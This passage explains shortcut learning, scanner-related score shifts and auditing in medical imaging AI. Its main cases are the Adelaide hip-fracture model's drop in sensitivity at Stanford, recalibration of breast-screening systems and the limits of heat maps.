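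Markers are easy to hide because people can see them, but other signals are much harder to find. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling examined such signals in a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public American study of knee disease, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

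Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The beer figure is not far below the Mount Sinai model's 0.78 for fractures, although the tasks are very different. Nobody would conclude that beer changes how a knee looks on an X-ray, but the same AUC for a medically plausible target might have been mistaken for a discovery.

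The researchers then tried to remove the influence of the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the clinical site. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that this was only marginally successful because the networks learned other patterns instead. According to Hill, a network prevented from using one signal will use another that it hadn't used before. The team also found that networks could predict the year an X-ray was taken, as Badgeley and colleagues had found at Mount Sinai.

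Some of the remaining signal may have been real anatomy. Men and women differ in how often they drink beer and in the shape of their knees, so a network could predict beer drinking better than chance from bone shape alone. Standardising the machines would not prevent this. Because anatomy may have contributed, the AUC of 0.73 doesn't measure how much the scanners and sites contributed.

Heatmaps would not resolve this either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article about the language people use for AI, calls the heatmaps that accompanied the bean predictions spurious. If a heatmap can highlight part of a knee as evidence about beans, then the 91% of heatmaps that emphasised anatomy in Yi's experiment are only weak evidence that the network was assessing the bones correctly.

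Hill and colleagues write that the ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential", and that a network trained for another task need not use it. A fracture detector has a visible break to learn from, whereas a network predicting bean consumption has no direct sign of the answer. Models should therefore be most likely to use shortcuts where the disease is hardest to see, as it was in the shrunken Mount Sinai films.

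### Changing how the model learns

Researchers can make a signal useless during training instead of hiding it. The simplest way is to balance the data so that fractures are equally common on every scanner. Balanced training data helped the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues and the model in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* that detected fluid around the lung.

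Balancing by discarding films can remove most of the training data. Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test set. If they had matched the training set in the same way, about 1,150 of its 17,587 films would have remained. Giving the films different weights would keep them all, but a few fracture films from unusual settings would then have a large influence on the model.

Adversarial training, which Badgeley and colleagues suggest but did not try, keeps the films and changes the goal. One part of the network predicts fractures while another tries to identify the scanner from the same internal features. Training adjusts those features to minimise

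fracture error − λ × scanner error

The scanner predictor, meanwhile, is trained to reduce its own error. The number λ sets how strongly training penalises features that reveal the scanner. If λ is too small, the features still reveal it. If λ is too large, the network may lose useful information about fractures, particularly when most fractures come from one machine, so that any feature that detects them also gives some indication of the scanner.

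This form of adversarial training requires a record of the signal to be removed. The Adelaide team could not have used it against scanner models missing from its data, and the knee experiment suggests that the model might have used another signal in place of the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues note that genomics researchers can estimate unrecorded confounders from patterns in the data. On hip films, however, the strongest unexplained pattern could be the patient's build or the fracture itself, and removing it could do harm.

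Many teams build on features from the same large pretrained networks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts encoded in those features can spread to several later tasks. The Mount Sinai study was a small example, since all 20 of its image models used the same ten numbers. But a network can encode a trait without using it, as the example of sex in large chest X-ray networks showed. Removing every recognisable trait from a pretrained network could therefore discard useful information for little benefit. It makes more sense to test whether each finished disease model relies on the trait.

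Other methods try to direct the network towards the right evidence. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes two for chest X-rays. One adjusts statistically for confounders during training, and the other combines the image with a record of where radiologists looked. For hips, gaze data could encourage a network to examine the femoral neck instead of a marker in the corner. Gaze data would help less against detector grain, which also covers the femoral neck.

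Researchers have proposed many ways to detect and reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024. A developer who tries one of these methods still needs films on which the shortcut no longer works to test the model. Films from another hospital change many signals at once, including some that nobody has thought to record.

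## The Adelaide model at Stanford

The Adelaide team tested its model on films from one other hospital, Stanford University Medical Center in California. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published the results in 2022, along with a direct comparison between the model and radiologists on Adelaide films. The model ranked films by likelihood of fracture nearly as well at Stanford as at Adelaide, but it missed a quarter of the Stanford fractures at the operating point the team had fixed beforehand.

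### Five radiologists and 400 hips

To compare the model with radiologists, the team randomly selected 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from the emergency department's test images. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the films on the high-quality monitors that Australian standards require for diagnosis. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. This was a fairer test of what people can read from the frontal film alone than the 2017 estimate from old reports, but according to Oakden-Rayner's thesis, all five radiologists worked for the same private practice.

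The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", rule a fracture out, or call one likely or unlikely. Both uncertain answers included a request for another scan. The main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as a fracture, so it recorded a miss when a radiologist called a broken hip a likely fracture and asked for a CT scan. The team chose this rule to estimate how often the model could spare patients a further scan and the resulting delay.

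Each radiologist's answers gave one sensitivity and one specificity, not a whole ROC curve. To get an AUC for the group, the team used a meta-analysis method, treating each radiologist as a separate study and fitting a curve to the five results.

| | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.994 | 0.988–0.999 |
| Radiologists, only "definitely fracture" counted | 0.969 | 0.960–0.978 |
| Radiologists, "likely fracture" counted as well | 0.985 | 0.958–1.000 |

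The last row comes from what the team called a forced choice experiment, although the radiologists did not read the films again. Counting their "likely" answers removed almost two-thirds of the gap, and the wider interval includes the model's AUC. The team objects that forced choice does not reflect clinical practice. A patient who waits for a CT scan does wait longer for surgery, but still gets the diagnosis. The study is good evidence that the model reads frontal films from its own hospital at least as well as these radiologists, but its claim that the model outperformed them depends a good deal on counting a sensible request for a scan as a failure.

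Eight other doctors read the same films on ordinary monitors like those on the wards. The three radiologists among them had an AUC of 0.943, and the five doctors from other specialties, who are more like the people who first see these films at night, had an AUC of 0.902.

According to the thesis, the team set the model's operating point by taking the highest sensitivity any reader had achieved, about 95%, and finding the score that gave the same sensitivity on the development images. That score was 0.62. They did not choose it using the test images, which would have made the result look better than it was. At 0.62, the model found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. No doctor in the study had a higher sensitivity or specificity.

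### Eighty-one films from California

The Stanford films came from a collection of 93,455 leg X-rays taken between 2003 and 2014, of which 2,620 showed a hip from the front. The researchers randomly picked 46 hips with a fracture and 100 without. After they excluded hips with metal implants and images with patient details printed on them, 40 fractures and 41 non-fractures remained. Later X-rays showing a surgical repair, or follow-up scans, had confirmed the fractures, and a radiologist had rechecked the other films. The researchers did not retrain or adjust the model.

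| Films | Operating point | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 400 | 0.62 | 0.994 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, 81 | 0.62 | 0.980 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, 81 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 87.8% |

The Stanford AUC had a 95% interval of 0.931 to 1.000 and did not differ significantly from the Adelaide result (p = 0.20). At 0.62, however, the model found only 30 of the 40 fractures. The team then looked for an operating point that would bring the sensitivity back above 95% and arrived at 0.0001, with five false alarms among the 41 non-fractures. (No whole number of fractures out of 40 gives 97.4%. The model probably found 39, which would be 97.5%.)

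Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that the drop in sensitivity "would make the system clinically unusable in the new environment" unless the hospital first worked out its own operating point.

### How the AUC held while sensitivity fell

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and "entirely disregards calibration", in the words of *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). Suppose that a different scanner has the effect of squaring every score in the earlier example of nine films:

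fractures: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 become 0.81, 0.64, 0.36, 0.09

non-fractures: 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 become 0.49, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025

The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.85. But at the old operating point of 0.55, the program now finds two fractures instead of three and gives no false alarms instead of one. Sensitivity fell from 75% to 50%, and specificity rose from 80% to 100%. Lowering the operating point to 0.30 restores the original figures.

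The Stanford results follow the same pattern. The 40 fractures and 41 non-fractures form 1,640 pairs, and an AUC of 0.980 means the model ranked about 33 of them wrongly. Thirty fractures scored above 0.62 and no non-fracture did, so all the wrong pairs involve the ten missed fractures. Those ten still scored higher than the non-fractures in about 92% of their 410 pairs. The model had usually responded to something on these films, but not strongly enough to reach 0.62.

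The new operating point of 0.0001 is poor evidence that Stanford's scores had collapsed in general, even though it is more than 6,000 times smaller than 0.62. Most of the fractures still scored above 0.62. Networks like this one tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, which partly explains the low figure, and very small scores can still differ meaningfully. The test set also had only 40 fractures, so a sensitivity above 95% allowed just one miss, and the fracture with the second-lowest score determined the operating point. One difficult film may have lowered it to 0.0001, and a slightly lower sensitivity target might have led to a much higher operating point.

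The result surprised the team. In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner writes that they "do not have a reasonable explanation" for it, since a model that keeps its AUC in a new population would seem bound to keep fairly stable sensitivity and specificity too. The journal article omits this passage and says only that the team knew of no earlier report of such behaviour in medical AI.

### Missed fractures per 1,000 images

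The article gives a fracture rate of 14% in the Adelaide emergency data. At that rate, 1,000 hip images include 140 fractures and 860 non-fractures.

| | Fractures missed, of 140 | False alarms, of 860 |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide results, operating point 0.62 | 6 | 4 |
| Stanford results, operating point 0.62 | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford results, operating point 0.0001 | 4 | 105 |

At 0.62, the model would miss nearly six times as many fractures, although a doctor would still look at the films. At the lower operating point, it would find almost all the fractures, but only 57% of its alarms would be real, compared with 97% in Adelaide. A hospital that ordered a CT or MRI scan after every alarm would scan about 105 people with intact hips.

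These numbers are rough because each of the 40 fractures counts for 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity. An exact 95% interval for 30 out of 40 runs from 59% to 87%, or between 18 and 58 missed fractures per 1,000 images. Even 87% is below the Adelaide interval of 91.8% to 97.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. For the lower operating point, five false alarms among the 41 images without fractures give an interval of 35 to 225 false alarms per 1,000 images. The true uncertainty is greater because the team chose this operating point and measured its performance on the same 81 images.

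The fracture rate is in doubt too, because the article gives both 640 and 356 as the number of fractures among the 4,577 emergency images. A count of 640 would mean that 14% of the hip images show a fracture, while 356 would mean that 8% do and that 14% is the share of whole pelvic films. The thesis gives an interval of 91.7% to 96.6% for sensitivity on these images, which is about as wide as 350 fractures would produce and so supports the smaller count. With that count, missed fractures would rise from about 4 per 1,000 images to 19.

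### What might have lowered the scores

*Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes several reasons why a model may behave differently at a new hospital. The hospital may use other scanners and imaging protocols, its doctors may define or label the disease differently, or the disease may look different in its patients. Any of these differences could have affected the Adelaide model at Stanford.

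Image processing is an obvious possible cause. If Stanford's machines or software made the edge of the bone look softer, a crack would stand out less and the score would fall. The framing may also have differed, since the Adelaide images were squares cropped from films of the whole pelvis, whereas the article describes the Stanford ones as X-rays of a single hip. A bone that fills more or less of the image than in the training images could lower the score.

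A different mix of fractures could also explain the lower sensitivity at Stanford. The difference would not be in location, since 45% of the Stanford fractures were in the femoral neck, almost exactly the share in the Adelaide reader study. But the article does not give the displacement of the Stanford fractures, and if more of them were faint cracks, sensitivity would probably be lower even with identical machines. The data also did not include the department, so the Stanford patients may not all have been emergency patients.

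The exclusions removed 59 of the 100 non-fractures but only 6 of the 46 fractures, so the final set of films may not be typical of Stanford. The high proportion of fractures, about half, cannot by itself explain the drop in sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated from the fracture films alone.

The model may also have relied partly on the scanner. If it had learned to associate the look of images from the Adelaide emergency department's machines with fractures, it would have given lower scores to Stanford films without that look, leading to both missed fractures and perfect specificity. But a model that responds only to cracks would produce the same pattern if the cracks looked fainter at Stanford. The matched test in the 2019 article does not show whether the model relied on the scanner, because the Adelaide data did not include scanner models, and the team did not test for scanner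 reliance at Stanford.

The team could narrow the possibilities by altering the Adelaide films to resemble Stanford's in sharpness, contrast and framing, and then scoring them again. If the same hips scored much lower, image processing would be enough to cause the shift without any difference in patients or selection.

### Score shifts in breast screening

Researchers have since studied the problem in far larger numbers of mammograms, where the effects of the machine are easier to separate from those of the patients. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, set the operating point of a breast cancer model on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested it on images from three others. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed a lot. The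 balance also shifted when the team sharpened the images to simulate what a manufacturer's software update might do, even though the patients and the scanner were the same.

The same thing has happened with software running in hospitals. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system at 12 screening sites in London without letting its results affect care. They had set its operating points using mammograms from 2016, and it was now reading mammograms from 2023. The AUC was 0.98 in both periods. Yet the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team changed the operating points, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

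At Stanford the scores were too low for the operating point, whereas in London they were too high. The cause in London was not purely technical, since the human readers' results had also changed since 2016. In the older data, however, Kelly and colleagues found that the system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on one machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

The largest shift appears in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, a study of a commercial system at a British screening service. At its preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, still well above the service's own rate of 5.0%. The system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, so each software version needed its own threshold. A hospital using a hip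 fracture detector could face the same problem without buying a new machine or changing the detector.

### Finding a local operating point

The direct remedy is to collect local films with known diagnoses and choose a new operating point from the scores. How many films that takes depends mainly on the number of fractures. If the model's sensitivity is about 95% and a hospital wants to know it to within three percentage points, it needs about

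0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 203 fractures

This means about 1,450 images at a fracture rate of 14%, and nearly 6,800 at Mount Sinai's rate of 3%. Breast screening requires similar effort. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening center to choose the operating point, and said it would do the same before any clinical use in the national program.

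The hospital should also test the new operating point on films it did not use to choose that point. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) describes a suitable design, which it applied to eye photographs. The researchers chose a threshold on 10% of the new images, measured its performance on the other 90%, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The Stanford images included only 40 fractures, so a random 10% would have included about four for choosing the threshold.

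Roschewitz and colleagues propose a method that matches the distribution of the model's scores at the new site to that at the old one, without needing diagnoses. For example, an image that scores higher than 90% of the new images receives the score that exceeded 90% of the old ones. The operating point stays the same. On the scanner with the worst shift, the method raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. About 250 patients from the new site were enough.

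The method works only if the two groups of patients are similar. In the Adelaide emergency data, at most about 14% of the images scored above 0.62. If the team had aligned the Stanford scores with these, about 11 of the 81 Stanford images would have scored above the operating point, so the model could have found no more than 11 of the 40 fractures. A hospital would need to align the scores using consecutive ordinary patients, and even then, emergency departments in Adelaide and California may see different proportions of broken hips.

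A new threshold may also fail on the next set of images. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), one way of processing CT images lowered the scores so much that a preset threshold of 0.5 missed all 242 slices with a lesion. The researchers used a separate set of validation images to choose lower thresholds that would catch at least 90% of the lesions there. On the test images, these thresholds caught every lesion but also flagged about 99% of the slices without one.

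Sometimes a model's ranking gets worse on new data, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports that the best threshold for a model that detects diabetic eye disease moved from 0.187 to 0.007 on a new collection of photographs. Even with the new threshold, sensitivity was only 67.6% and specificity 77.7%, because the AUC had fallen to 0.795. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* describes a similar loss for a model that grades femoral neck fractures on X-rays and CT scans. Its average AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on external patients. Grading a fracture is harder than detecting one, so the comparison with the Adelaide model is loose. The Adelaide model seems to have kept nearly all its ability to rank hips at Stanford, although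 an AUC of 0.931, the bottom of the interval, would be a noticeable drop from its original 0.994.

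## What the audit of the Adelaide model found

The Adelaide model missed fractures at its own hospital as well as at Stanford. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the fractures in the Adelaide test data by type to see whether the missed ones had anything in common. The model had found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones, in which the broken ends have barely moved, and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the middle of the femoral neck.

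Hidden stratification occurs when a model does badly on a subgroup that nobody has labeled, and the failure doesn't show in the overall score. The numbers of missed fractures below are estimates from the published percentages.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% | about 12 |
| Just below the ball of the joint (subcapital) | 169 | 98.7% | about 2 |
| Middle of the neck (cervical) | 81 | 91.1% | about 7 |
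| Through the bony prominences (pertrochanteric) | 319 | 99.7% | about 1 |
| Below the prominences (subtrochanteric) | 29 | 95.7% | about 1 |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% | about 4 |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% | about 3 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% | 0 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% | about 1 |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the misses. (The displacement rows add up to about eight misses instead of 12, so the published figures are not fully consistent.)

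Small groups have little effect on the overall figure because it is an average weighted by size. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total, so

0.94 × 98.6% + 0.06 × 90.0% = 98.1%

If the model had missed all 38 subtle fractures and done no worse on the others, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%. Yet doctors most need help with these fractures, since a severely displaced hip is usually obvious.

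The 2019 figures probably come from an operating point below 0.62, the value the team used later. At 0.62, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 94.5% on nearly the same number of emergency fractures. The model would probably have missed more than one in ten subtle fractures at that operating point.

### Searching for a group that nobody has labeled

The 2019 paper describes three search methods. The hip results came from schema completion, in which an expert writes a fuller list of labels before looking at the model's errors and then applies it to the test images. A professional body could publish such a list so that every developer could report results for the same subgroups. But the labeling takes a long time, and the method cannot find a subgroup the expert did not think of.

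In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a shared feature. This takes less work and can reveal something unexpected, but the auditor has to notice the pattern. A rare type of case may produce only one or two mistakes, which are probably too few to show one.

In algorithmic measurement, software sorts the images first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides the images into a chosen number of groups so that each image is close to its group's average. They measured closeness using the network's internal features, tried two to five groups, and compared error rates. A person still has to look at the group with the most errors and work out what its images share.

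They tested the last two methods on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. John Zech, one of the Mount Sinai researchers, had released the model, a copy of a well-known chest X-ray network. It detected a collapsed lung with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the patients the model missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The team then labeled the test films for drains and calculated the results separately for films with and without them.

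| Films | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how the model did on treated patients. A drain is much easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, and the model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of one. A hospital relying on the figure of 0.87 would have overestimated how well the model worked on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

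Clustering revealed the same problem without the drain labels. Drains appeared in 84% of the collapsed-lung films in the group with few errors and in 17% of those in the group with many. Clustering was of little use on a collection of bone X-rays. The model's AUC was only 0.76 for worn joints, compared with 0.91 for abnormalities overall, but worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference few people would notice.

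On a hip X-ray, the closest equivalent to a drain is a screw or plate from an earlier operation. The Adelaide team had excluded hips containing metal from the data, so the model could not use that shortcut.

### Setting the scope and ranking the risks

The audit combined schema completion and error auditing with a longer procedure, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), using the Adelaide model as their example. They adapted the procedure from a framework by Raji and colleagues for organisations that check their own AI systems. In her thesis, Oakden-Rayner explains that the purpose is to find a model's worst mistakes, because a model with good average performance can still make errors that no human expert would.

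Oakden-Rayner carried out the audit. She had also corrected the training labels and helped to develop the model, so the audit was internal. Liu and colleagues allow internal audits but expect hospitals to run their own too, since a hospital knows how its staff will use a model and can change how they use it.

The audit began with the model's intended use, which was to detect hip fractures on frontal X-rays in the emergency department. An alarm would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, another scan. The aim was to shorten the wait for surgery and avoid some unnecessary imaging. Writing down this sequence helps an auditor see how each error could affect patients. A missed fracture could delay admission, while a false alarm could put someone with an intact hip in an orthopaedic bed.

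The auditor then did a failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a process could go wrong. They scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for how often it might occur. A severity score of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone, or destroy trust in the system. An occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months.

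The Adelaide data roughly show where a missed fracture falls on that scale. The emergency department supplied about 1,600 pelvic films a year between 2005 and 2015. If 14% showed a fracture and the model missed 5.5% of those, it would miss about one fracture a month.

Auditors combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number. In an invented example, a missed fracture might score 4 for severity and 2 for occurrence, and a needless CT scan 2 and 4. Both get an 8, although most patients would much rather have the needless scan. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or using it to set a cutoff for acceptable risk. It only helps an auditor decide what to investigate first.

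Such an analysis normally also includes a score for how easily staff would detect the failure before it did harm. The hip audit left this score out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures in the existing workflow, so nearly all would have scored the same. This difficulty is worrying for a hospital that expects its doctors to catch the model's mistakes.

The auditor also collected the model, its design documents, the results of earlier tests and heat maps for the test images. Liu and colleagues recommend obtaining information about hospital processes as well, and they name the scanner as a variable an auditor might test. Without scanner records, the audit could not compare the model's error rates across scanners.

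### Patient and fracture subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran the subgroup tests on the 400 hips from the reader study, which let them compare the model with the five radiologists. The radiologists' AUCs are again based on counting only "definitely fracture" as a fracture.

| Subgroup | Hips or fractures | Model AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 years | 53 | 0.993 | 0.970 |
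| 40–60 years | 63 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 61–80 years | 59 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Over 80 years | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mildly displaced | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderately displaced | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severely displaced | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Cervical fractures | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |

The model's AUC was about the same for men (0.996) and women (0.994). It was lowest for patients over 80, and the radiologists also did worse on them than on patients between 40 and 80.

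The Adelaide model's AUC among patients over 80 was 0.988. A model that detected only age would have an AUC close to 0.5 in this group, because it would rank people of similar age almost at random. This is evidence that the Adelaide model did not rely on age alone, which agrees with its result on the matched test.

The article reports "no obviously aberrant model behaviour" in these subgroups. That conclusion is reasonable for most of them, but subtle fractures deserve more attention than the article gives them. They were the only group in which the radiologists had a higher AUC than the model, and the 2019 analysis had already found a weakness there. However, only nine of the 400 hips had subtle fractures, too few to show whether the radiologists or the model performed better on them.

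The radiologists' figures also seem unreliable. Their AUC was lower for severely displaced fractures (0.946) than for subtle ones (0.982), although severely displaced fractures are much easier to see. Fitting a curve to five people's answers on a small set of fractures can evidently give odd results, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

### Ten errors

At the operating point of 0.62, the model made ten errors on the 400 hips, an error rate of 2.5%. The article describes them as "nine false negatives and one false negative", but the last must be a false positive, because a specificity of 99.5% on 200 intact hips means one false positive.

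Oakden-Rayner reviewed all ten and noticed that abnormal bones or joints were common among them. She then searched the 400 images for similar hips and found six. Some had Paget's disease, in which the body replaces bone too quickly and leaves it enlarged, weak and coarse in texture. The others had a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the joint.

The model got three of these six hips wrong. According to the pictures published by Liu and colleagues, it missed two of the three fractures and wrongly flagged one of the three intact hips as fractured. The study's only false alarm was therefore on an abnormal hip. The model made seven errors on the other 394 hips, a rate of 1.8%.

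One of those seven was a missed fracture that should have been easy to detect, because the bone had shifted a long way and the outer edge of the femoral neck was clearly broken. But the inner edge still seemed to form a smooth curve with the lower border of the pelvis. Doctors call this curve Shenton's line, and a break in it suggests a fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the displaced pieces may have lined up by chance into a false Shenton's line, and that this may have led the model to classify the hip as intact. They add that little can be concluded from one error.

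The subgroup results suggest that the model detected some sign of the missed fracture. Its AUCs for moderately and severely displaced fractures both round to 1.000. Pairing each of the 74 severe fractures with each of the 200 intact hips gives 14,800 pairs, and the model can have ranked at most seven of them wrongly. If the missed fracture was one of the 74, at most seven intact hips scored higher. Its score may simply have been too low to reach the 0.62 threshold, as happened with many of the missed fractures at Stanford. This is tentative because the published subgroup AUCs do not average to the overall 0.994, as they should if they were all calculated with the same intact hips.

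The remaining six missed fractures had no obvious feature in common, apart from the subgroups that the team had already tested. The published sensitivity and specificity imply about 60 to 70 errors on the full set of 4,577 emergency images. Reviewing all of them would have taken longer but might have revealed patterns that were not visible in ten errors.

The audit found that the model made errors on unusual anatomy, which is a different problem from the one the matched test exposed at Mount Sinai. Paget's disease changes the bone, so a network trained on few such hips could misjudge them even if it used only the bone in the image. None of the audit's findings shows that the model relied on the scanner, the urgency of the order or any other part of the hospital's workflow.

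### How much three errors in six can prove

The model made errors on three of the six abnormal hips, but six hips are too few to estimate its error rate on such cases reliably. The exact 95% interval around the 50% figure runs from 11.8% to 88.2%.

Even so, the whole interval lies above the overall error rate of 2.5%. If someone had picked the six hips without knowing the results, the chance of getting three or more of the ten errors would have been about 1 in 4,600.

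Oakden-Rayner knew the results, which weakens the calculation. People who look through ten errors can usually find something that a few of them share, such as a bent knee or a pale film. The group also combines two conditions, and a narrower or wider definition would have given a different error rate. But a pattern this strong is hard to produce by searching alone. Someone who tried 100 unrelated features, each present in six of the 400 hips, would have only about a 2% chance of finding one that matched the errors so well.

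In the article, the team expected readers to doubt the statistical reliability of such small groups but considered those doubts irrelevant, because an audit is meant to discover possible sources of harm, not to establish a statistically robust effect. Liu and colleagues agree that subgroup tests in an audit do not test hypotheses. Small groups make real differences easy to miss, and testing many groups produces false findings, so they recommend confirming any worrying result in a large enough sample.

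That is a good reason to look for problems, but not to stop at six cases. A hospital should watch the model more closely on deformed hips without waiting for statistical significance. About 20 new hips with abnormal bone would be enough to check a difference this large. Three or more errors among them would occur only about 1% of the time if the true error rate were 2.5%, but almost always if it were 50%.

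The team may already have had images of those hips. Six in 400 is 1.5%, and at that rate the full set of emergency images could contain several dozen more. The true number is probably lower, because the 400 hips came from older patients on average and included far more fractures than the full set. Searching the radiology reports for "Paget" would have been an easy way to start looking.

### What the heat maps can show

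The audit also used heat maps, which the team made with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). This method starts from the last set of pattern maps inside the network. For each map, the software calculates how much the fracture score would rise if the map's values rose slightly, and uses the answer as a weight:

heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the maps and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The software sets negative results to zero and stretches the rest over the X-ray.

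The Adelaide model's heat maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line. They almost never showed much activity along the outer edge, even when it was plainly broken and the model had correctly reported a fracture. This pattern would fit the explanation for the displaced fracture that the model missed. The team was concerned by this but warned that heat maps have known failings.

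Cheng, Ho and colleagues in Taiwan had offered the same kind of map as reassurance in *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization* (2019). They first taught a network to recognise body parts on 25,505 X-rays of limbs, then trained it on 3,605 pelvic X-rays from the trauma registry of Chang Gung Memorial Hospital. They removed the printed labels from the pelvic films so that the network could not use a side marker as a clue. On 100 new films, half of them with a fracture, the network had an AUC of 0.98, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 84%.

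A radiologist compared 49 heat maps with the original films, and in 47 of them the highlighted area contained the fracture. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this "provided evidence that the model indeed recognized the hip fracture."

However, the patients with fractures in their development data were 72 years old on average, and the others were 45. If the ages in each group followed a bell curve, ranking the patients by age alone would give an AUC of about

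Φ((72.3 − 44.9) / √(16.7² + 20.5²)) = 0.85

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and 16.7 and 20.5 are the standard deviations of the ages. Only 42% of the fracture patients were men, compared with 68% of the others, so sex was another possible clue. The network could have gained a good deal from signs of age and sex, and many of those signs are in the hip. Bone thins with age, and a heat map centered on the hip looks the same whether the network responded to thin bone or to a crack.

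The heat maps are some evidence that the network used more than age or the scanner. The films showed the whole pelvis, and the maps nearly always highlighted the broken hip. Age and scanner were the same for both hips, so they alone could not explain this. But a fracture also turns the leg and makes the surrounding tissue swell. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the maps might reflect the alignment of the thigh bone or the swelling, and that the exact features the network used are unknown.

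The maps are also coarse. Cheng and colleagues shrank each film to 512 by 512 pixels, and in the standard form of their network the last maps are only 16 by 16. Each square covers a sixteenth of the film's width, which is far wider than a crack. The 47 in 49 figure also leaves out false alarms. A specificity of 84% means the network wrongly flagged eight of the 50 patients without a fracture, and the maps for those eight might have shown what else it responded to.

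The same weaknesses apply when a heat map looks alarming. Both edges of the femoral neck usually break together, so a network could detect most fractures from the inner edge alone, and an outer edge that is cold on the heat map need not lead to errors. A better test would be to digitally repair the inner edge on films with an obvious break in the outer one and see whether the fracture score fell sharply. If it did on many films, the missed displaced fracture would be an example of a general weakness.

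Liu and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, which they call adversarial testing. They cite DeGrave and colleagues, who used several such tests to show that side markers and shoulder position could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The hip article describes subgroup tests and a review of errors, but no adversarial test.

### What a hospital could do about the errors

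An audit ends with decisions about how to reduce the risks. Developers can add more examples of the difficult cases to the training data, give the existing ones more weight, change the operating point or narrow the intended use. A hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can require a person to check certain results, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital would switch the model off immediately. Staff would then not have to argue about whether the latest results are bad enough.

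The Adelaide audit recommended further monitoring of the model's performance on deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed the problem, the team could exclude these hips from the model's intended use. In the 400 test images, excluding them would have removed six hips and three of the ten errors.

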